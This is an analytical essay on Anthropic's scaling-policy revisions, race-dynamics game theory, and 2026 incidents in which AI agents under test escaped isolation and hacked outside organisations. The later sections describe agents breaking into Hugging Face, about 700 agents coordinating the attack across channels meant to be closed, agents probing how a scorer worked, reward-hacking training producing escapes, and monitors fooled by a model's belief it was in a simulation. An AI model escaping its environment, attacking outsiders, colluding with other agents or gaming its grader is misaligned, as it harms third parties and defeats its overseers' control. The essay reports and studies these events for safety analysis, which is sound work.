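A footnote in the policy already dealt with competitors. It allowed Anthropic to relax its precautions if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' language models were just as dangerous, since that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic could therefore change its own promise, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

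Anthropic loosened its terms in stages. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, trace how the emergency exception grew. Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its precautions if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent precautions. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so a reader could easily miss how conditional the commitment had become.

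### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the company's general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections, such as classifiers (programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons). The recommendations for the industry now include security strong enough to stop most thefts by states, and a requirement that developers make a strong argument that their most advanced systems won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

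Two narrower promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

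Neither promise applies when Anthropic has close rivals and one of them is careless. Competition discourages precautions most in that situation, which is also when the 2023 promise would have been hardest to keep.

Version 3.0 adds disclosure requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier ones it uses internally. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, reasoning that the 2023 footnote had ruled out, the board and the trust must approve the report. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits much important information. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it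 wants to, and version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews.

### The reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason is what it calls a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on all the leading developers. If one stopped to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

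Whether a lone pause by Anthropic would raise the total risk of a catastrophe depends on how much risk its models add and how much extra risk less careful rivals would add without Anthropic at the frontier. Suppose that Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points. If rivals would add another 3, the pause raises the total risk by 1 point. If they would add only 1, the pause lowers it by 1 point. Anthropic estimates neither quantity in the policy, and it has a commercial interest in believing that the second is larger.

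In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, the tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the planned safeguards were also probably impossible for any one company to implement alone. The think tank RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to keep out the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

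Williams and Freund report that the promise also discouraged honest testing. Testers have a motive not to find that a model has crossed a threshold if that finding could force a costly pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold known as AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do the work of a junior researcher at the company. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, so dropping the threshold avoided less than the timing might suggest. The testers' motive is still a real problem, but it is also an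 argument for having somebody else do the assessment, which would remove the conflict of interest without removing the promise.

Williams and Freund at first criticized the rewrite. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a Risk Report admitting high risk would draw less public scrutiny than breaking a promise to pause. An actual pause could also have been a credible warning to governments. They feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own logic it should push harder for regulation than it has.

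They nevertheless came to a more favourable view, in particular because they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports make the company more transparent. They were also less worried than others about the loss of the promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. As they see it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception, or drop it openly, and they prefer the last. That preference is reasonable if the promise was sure to fail. They also list intermediate steps that Anthropic could have taken alone without giving up much, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring a board vote before each release of a sufficiently capable model. A collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't take those steps.

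The original policy had effects while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy forced it to build its weapons classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Rivals copied, and legislators then required, the parts of the policy that developers could adopt and still compete, but neither group adopted a duty to stop.

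### A race between two companies

A game shows why a promise to stop is hard to keep. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Replacing either chief executive makes no difference unless the new one values the outcomes differently. If A promises unconditionally to pause and keeps the promise, B races and A gets 0, the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

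Suppose a regulator fines any company that races. Let *f* be the size of the fine and *p* the probability that the regulator detects the racing and imposes the fine. A company gains exactly 1 by racing, whatever the other company does, so pausing becomes the better choice when *pf* is greater than 1. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to be above 4, which is more than a company earns by racing alone. If it catches three in four, a fine of 1.4 is enough, so better inspection can take the place of larger fines.

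The regulator has not made AI less profitable, the companies less ambitious or their rivalry weaker, but each company now gets 3 instead of 1. The incentive to race is a structural cause, but institutions can still change what a company gains by racing.

The fine has to apply to both companies. If A expects to pay 2 for racing and B expects to pay nothing, A pauses, B races, and A again gets 0. A national law can therefore have the same effect on domestic companies as a promise to pause unilaterally, if their closest rivals are abroad.

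With conditional promises, by contrast, each company will pause as long as it has strong evidence that the other is pausing. Both pausing and both racing are then stable, and which one happens depends on what each company can find out about the other. Anthropic's second remaining promise is close to this kind. An institution could help without penalizing anyone, by providing evidence that both companies believe.

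### What the game leaves out

Real companies face this choice more than once. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and each company pauses until the other races, then races in every later round. Pausing throughout has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − δ), while racing now has an expected payoff of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good once δ reaches one third, so two companies that expect to keep competing could restrain each other without a regulator.

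Dasdan objects that this kind of cooperation requires patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions, and that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. Imperfect observation seems to make cooperation harder but not impossible. In the calculation, if a company can race for two rounds before its rival finds out, cooperation requires the probability of another round to be at least 58 per cent instead of 33. A more serious problem is that the game may end. A company that expects the winner of the next round to dominate the industry permanently will treat δ as close to zero, and repetition won't restrain it.

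The table also leaves out the companies' own fear of disaster. Suppose each company that races adds a probability *q* of a disaster in which both companies lose *L*. Like the expected fine, the expected loss *qL* makes pausing the better choice when it exceeds 1. If *q* is 5 per cent, *L* would have to be above 20. Fear alone might then make a company stop, but only if its own restraint lowers the risk. If it thinks a rival will cause the disaster anyway, it gains nothing by stopping, and if it thinks it would be the more careful leader, its fear becomes a reason to race. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 uses this last argument.

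Finally, a company has options between stopping and racing at full speed, such as skimping a little on precautions or stopping only its riskiest work.

### Safety as a matter of degree

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

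A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1. Teams therefore choose less safety when there are more of them or more enmity between them. A wider range of capability leads them to choose more safety, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. The next table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2, meaning the range of capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

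| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between five teams cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent when no team knows who is ahead, and by about a third when they all know. Merging five teams into two also lowers the risk in every case in the table, but it can raise the risk in other cases where teams know only their own capability. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

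In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race surprisingly becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut corners. This result need not count against Risk Reports and outside inspectors, since it concerns knowledge of capability, not safety. The model doesn't let teams make safety agreements and check that others are keeping them, which is what inspectors would be for. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that greater trust between teams could make such agreements possible.

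When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions even without a promise. Anthropic's first remaining promise is to delay while it has a significant lead, but the model predicts that a company in that position would be careful anyway, so a promise would have to apply in a close race to change behaviour.

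The model exaggerates some pressures. In the model, there is only one race, with one winner, and the team that comes second earns nothing from its product. In reality, several companies earn billions from AI models of similar quality. Precautions also always slow a team down in the model, but a security lapse can delay a company more than the precautions would have, as both companies that paused in the summer of 2026 had just learned.

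### The summer pauses

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Forlini (2026) reported OpenAI's response on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause covered only the reinforcement learning that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error on practice tasks. The company's largest planned run of such training stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also stopped many other uses of its unreleased model Astra until it could move them to more secure computers.

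Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it had stopped using the higher-risk simulated environments in which models practise for reinforcement learning on unreleased models. OODA Loop's account makes clear that this was narrower than the several-week pause in training unreleased models that Nolan (2026) described in Fortune. By the end of August Anthropic had resumed most of the paused training, but some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring. It had also briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended tests by outsiders. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic gave no restart date for the outside tests.

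Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems where it tests models. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some product teams had stopped developing new features. According to Gizmodo, that reassignment began in early April, so some of the company's restraint was not a reaction to the July incidents.

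### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, in addition to the run it had already stopped. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would restart only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

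Three days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| Company | Date | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
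| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the two-week pause |
| Anthropic | Disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, some longer |
| Anthropic | Disclosed 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | No end date given |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
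| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |

### Restraint without a promise

In 2026, two leading competitors stopped valuable work within weeks of each other, though no law or treaty required it. Dasdan's December 2025 claim that voluntary pauses in AI development "fail to materialize" therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Anthropic stopped six months after giving up its general promise to pause, so a company can stop without such a promise.

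It is harder to say whether the old promise would have produced a longer pause. The promise depended on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Williams and Freund note that its later versions never made cyber operations a formal category, so the agents' behaviour might not have triggered it. If it had, Anthropic would have had to meet a published standard before resuming, whereas in August it could resume when it judged itself ready.

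The pauses are weak evidence that companies will sacrifice their own interests for public safety, because the incidents had changed those interests. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. In the two-company game, this makes racing less attractive, so a company may stop out of the same self-interest that made it race. The similar dates do not show that the two companies were cooperating either, because both had suffered the same kind of accident in the same month and each had its own reason to stop.

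The summer pauses also set the companies back only slightly. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for two weeks and then continued at its old pace would be about 8 per cent behind where it would have been. After a six-month stop, it would be behind by a factor of almost three. The pauses were only partial, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Companies that can accept a two-week delay despite competition may still be unable to accept a six-month one, which is closer to what the 2023 promise could have required.

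The September decisions are better evidence of costly restraint. OpenAI stopped a much wider range of work without setting a date to resume it, and gave up a planned release while its rivals were still selling new models. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so commercial caution may partly explain these decisions. The pause was less than two weeks old on 7 October, too recent to show whether OpenAI would keep to it if a competitor pulled ahead.

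Both companies decided what to stop, how long to stop it, and what counted as a sufficient repair. They had also failed to foresee the problem. In its later analysis, Anthropic conceded that nothing in its pre-release tests had indicated misbehaviour this severe. A company can pause only in response to a danger it notices, and these two noticed after the damage was done. A pause like this would come too late if the damage were irreversible.

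### From pausing alone to pausing together

Neither company presented its pause as a substitute for common rules. In an August post quoted by Axios, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Lawfulness is a concern because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Part of the obstacle to a joint pause is therefore institutional, and a government could remove that part by approving an agreement or by ordering the pause itself.

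On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

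Altman's reply fits the logic of conditional promises, since one company offered something it could manage alone and a rival then matched it. The two companies agreed on inspection, but neither had promised to slow down by a given amount. They had endorsed the idea of coordinated pacing without settling who would decide the pace.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

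In the game, evaluators and auditors raise *p*, the chance of detecting a company that races. Detection is useful even without a fine, because it gives rivals the evidence that conditional promises depend on. But the accord sets no legal penalty, so the penalty *f* consists only of how customers, investors and employees would react to an auditor's criticism. If an auditor caught three violations in four, a company would have to lose at least a third more from that reaction than it gained by racing for the reaction to deter it. A government could make up any shortfall with fines or by withholding contracts, but Trump has shown little interest in doing so. CBS News reported that in the days before the signing he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

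## The AI test incidents of 2026 and two theories of accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. If such accidents follow from the nature of the systems, even an excellent laboratory will have them. If they follow from careless testing, better procedures could prevent them. Researchers who study organisations have disagreed about the same question since the 1980s, mainly using nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and bombers as examples.

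### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Each fault was minor, and the operators' response made sense given what they could see.

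In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, often because the parts share a pipe or a power supply. On an assembly line, by contrast, everyone can see which station has stopped and which ones will stop next. A system is tightly coupled when it has little slack, so steps follow one another quickly and nobody can pause the process to work out what is wrong. A reactor, for example, keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since an error in the timetable can usually wait a few days to be fixed.

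In a system with complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents normal because they are inherent in the design, though they may still be rare. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow orders immediately. Perrow thought no organisation could fully satisfy both demands.

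This leaves the managers of such a system with almost no remedy, but a legislature can still close a plant that no manager can make safe. Perrow's own conclusion was institutional. He compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with its benefits and the cost of doing without it, and recommended that society abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict DNA research and some shipping, and improve the rest, including chemical plants and air travel.

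### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that had fewer serious accidents than seemed likely given their work, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, a crew with many very young members launches and lands jets within a minute of each other on a crowded deck, close to fuel and explosives.

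Researchers studying aircraft carriers found several habits that helped prevent accidents. Leaders put safety ahead of output and paid for constant training. Jobs overlapped, so one person could catch another's mistake. Orders normally came down through the ranks, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing, and would not be punished for a false alarm. These carriers could switch between central and local control, which partly answers Perrow's objection that the two conflict.

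La Porte and his colleagues chose organisations with good records, so we can't tell from their work how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. An aircraft carrier's safety system also exists partly because mistakes on deck are so obviously deadly that the Navy spends heavily on preventing them. An organisation whose dangers are less visible may never build such a system.

### Sagan's test on the nuclear arsenal

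The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear arsenal as a hard case for Perrow's theory. Its operators had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, so high-reliability theory would predict few dangerous failures. If Perrow was right, the archives should contain a history of close calls.

Sagan found many nuclear close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence. The alarm spread to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. In 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a training program appeared on the screens of the real warning centre.

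Sagan's most telling example is the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 while carrying four hydrogen bombs. The Air Force had sent it there to watch over an early-warning radar, as a backup in case communications failed. If the bomber had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, which would have looked like a Soviet attack. The backup had created a new way for the warning system to fail. Sagan also found that the military often learned little from such events, because the people who reported on them had reasons to protect themselves and their units.

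He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. An obvious objection is that no American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and that somebody or something stopped each close call. La Porte and Rochlin also rejected treating the two theories as rivals, since they had described how some organisations achieve reliability and had not claimed that accidents are always preventable.

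The lack of an accidental detonation is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent a year, the United States would still have had a 64 per cent chance of getting through 45 years without one. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. The record therefore counts against a very high annual risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Close calls are also ambiguous, because each is evidence both that the system produces dangerous failures and that its safeguards sometimes work. Even if Perrow is right that the risk never reaches zero, better institutional procedures could still reduce it greatly.

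### The break-ins at three developers

The largest of the AI incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its released products have. Agents got out of their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and copied a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

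Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the case at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited.

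The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many already had an answer that would have passed, and the break-in could not have improved their scores. They kept going because they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained their answer.

Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their inquiry. OpenAI chose the period they could study, and the inquiry did not cover the company's earlier training incidents or planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on the premises and more than a thousand very long records, so they delegated much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. They took no payment, but they admit that they made some decisions about the report partly to avoid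 discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company whose test environments it was using. Some models treated the outside systems as part of the exercise, the reverse of the false alarm of 1979. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

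Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Representative Casar's office had objected in a letter that the earliest incident then known went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident strengthens that criticism, since Anthropic took until August to find it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

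Meta made the next disclosure on 5 August, when it said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said the model had neither escaped from an isolated environment nor carried out a sophisticated attack, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

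The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately switched off both models' safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic notes that it had also deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

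Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated.

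Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Their safeguards were off, so the results can't show how many of the ten incidents the safeguards would have prevented. To find out, testers would need to run the same models on the same challenge, randomly assigning each run to have safeguards on or off. If 122 runs with safeguards produced no unsanctioned action, the true rate with safeguards would probably be below 2.5 per cent. To detect a fall from 8 per cent to 4, the institute would need more than 500 runs in each group. It would also have to compare each model's runs with and without safeguards, because Mythos 5 accounted for most of the incidents.

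The usual safeguards block requests to write attack software, so a fully protected model might refuse the challenge, and a refusal would count as a run without an incident. A fairer comparison would use a monitor that let the agent attack its assigned target but stopped it from attacking anything else. The testers would have to report both how many challenges the agents still solved and how many outsiders they attacked.

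OpenAI has run something closer to this experiment. After the July incident, it repeated the kind of test that had gone wrong, this time with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team in July more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own results, and it already knew what to look for. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would be a very large institutional effect. It would cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven, and perhaps to none, since the agents had recruited one another.

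Anthropic's results were more mixed. Its classifiers for a released model would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth, and the safeguards in one of its products would have blocked two of them. But some of its new monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation.

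Perrow warned about backups that fail for the same reason as the thing they protect. Two independent checks that each miss one attack in ten will both miss only one in a hundred. But if a monitor is wrong whenever the model it checks is wrong, adding the monitor helps little. High-reliability theory relies heavily on overlapping checks, and AI developers increasingly use AI models to provide them, so the protection they add depends heavily on how often the monitor and the model make the same mistake.

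### Shared causes and a shared contractor

| Who ran or commissioned the test | When | How agents reached outside systems | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | They defeated the isolation | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Irregular's tests had been left open by mistake | Break-ins in four incidents |
| Meta | Disclosed in August | A test by Irregular was open by mistake | Break-in at one company |
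| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | The institute allowed internet access | Failed attempts, no known harm |

After two companies disclosed incidents within nine days, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that this did not establish an industry pattern. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, four organisations were known to have had incidents. That looks like evidence of a structural cause, because rival companies and a government body are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

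But the cases aren't independent. Meta's break-in and all of Anthropic's happened in tests run or built by one contractor, Irregular. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Irregular linked Meta's case to the same problem as earlier ones. According to Axios, Irregular also found a case involving OpenAI. Developers that rely on one supplier will tend to have accidents together. The remedy for these cases is the fairly ordinary one of having someone check before each test that the internet connection is closed.

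Closing the connection would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents broke through isolation that the company had tested. The UK institute had opened the connection on purpose. In these cases, as in the others, capable agents worked on difficult tasks without the safeguards that protect the public. Testers remove the safeguards for a good reason, to learn what the model can do without them. The tests, like the bomber at Thule, are a safety measure that created a danger of its own.

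Another possible shared cause is training. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating. To test the effect of this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, misbehaved less. The experiment supports the idea that similar training produces similar accidents at different companies, though it took place in simulations rather than on the real internet. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

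Anthropic's account also shows how pressure to move fast can produce flawed training. By spring 2026 the company was making practice environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The pace of development is a structural cause, but Anthropic temporarily weakened its effect by slowing down and checking its work.

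In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It revised that view in September, and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuit of their task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the outside systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. On Woodward's account of causation, both claims can be true, because changing either the models or the test environments would have changed the outcome. Anthropic searched the models' training for a single root cause of the biased reasoning but did not find one.

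An outsider would need more access to do better. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. It also wants experiments that leave out parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Without such experiments, investigators can only guess how much structural causes contributed.

### How well the two theories fit

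OpenAI's case has the complex interactions that Perrow described, in a combination nobody had planned for. Agents with separate tasks affected one another through a service they happened to share, and a mistaken belief about the scoring led hundreds of them towards an outside company.

AI tests are, however, less tightly coupled than reactors. A laboratory can usually stop a test without doing damage, whereas a reactor goes on producing heat after it is shut down. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. By Perrow's criteria, then, a test laboratory is closer to a university than to a reactor, and he would expect it to recover from most failures. This comparison assumes that somebody is monitoring the tests, and it is less reassuring once agents are operating on other people's computers, because they act quickly and their developer may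 no longer control every machine they are using.

OpenAI's agents first got unauthorised access to the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. When the same activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know what the earlier observations meant. The security team repaired the damaged service, the tests resumed, and agents regained access the day the repair was finished. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, eight weeks after the first unauthorised access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several signs and failed to act on others.

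High-reliability theory applies well to failures like this one. On an aircraft carrier, the person who noticed the problem in May could have stopped the operation. Sagan would add that companies have reasons not to build that kind of organisation, since stopping a test delays work and raising an alarm may embarrass a colleague. Both points concern how people run a laboratory, and neither implies that the July accident was inevitable.

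### The new procedures

Several of OpenAI's changes resemble the rules on an aircraft carrier's deck. The company now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company has also made clearer who must respond to a warning and who may restart the work. It is also training models to stop and report broken tasks, which directly addresses the problem of impossible tasks. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

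Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection and now wants several. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and verify the block before each evaluation. It also asked them to make sure that tasks are solvable, tell the model plainly what it may not touch, and use a monitor to end any run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

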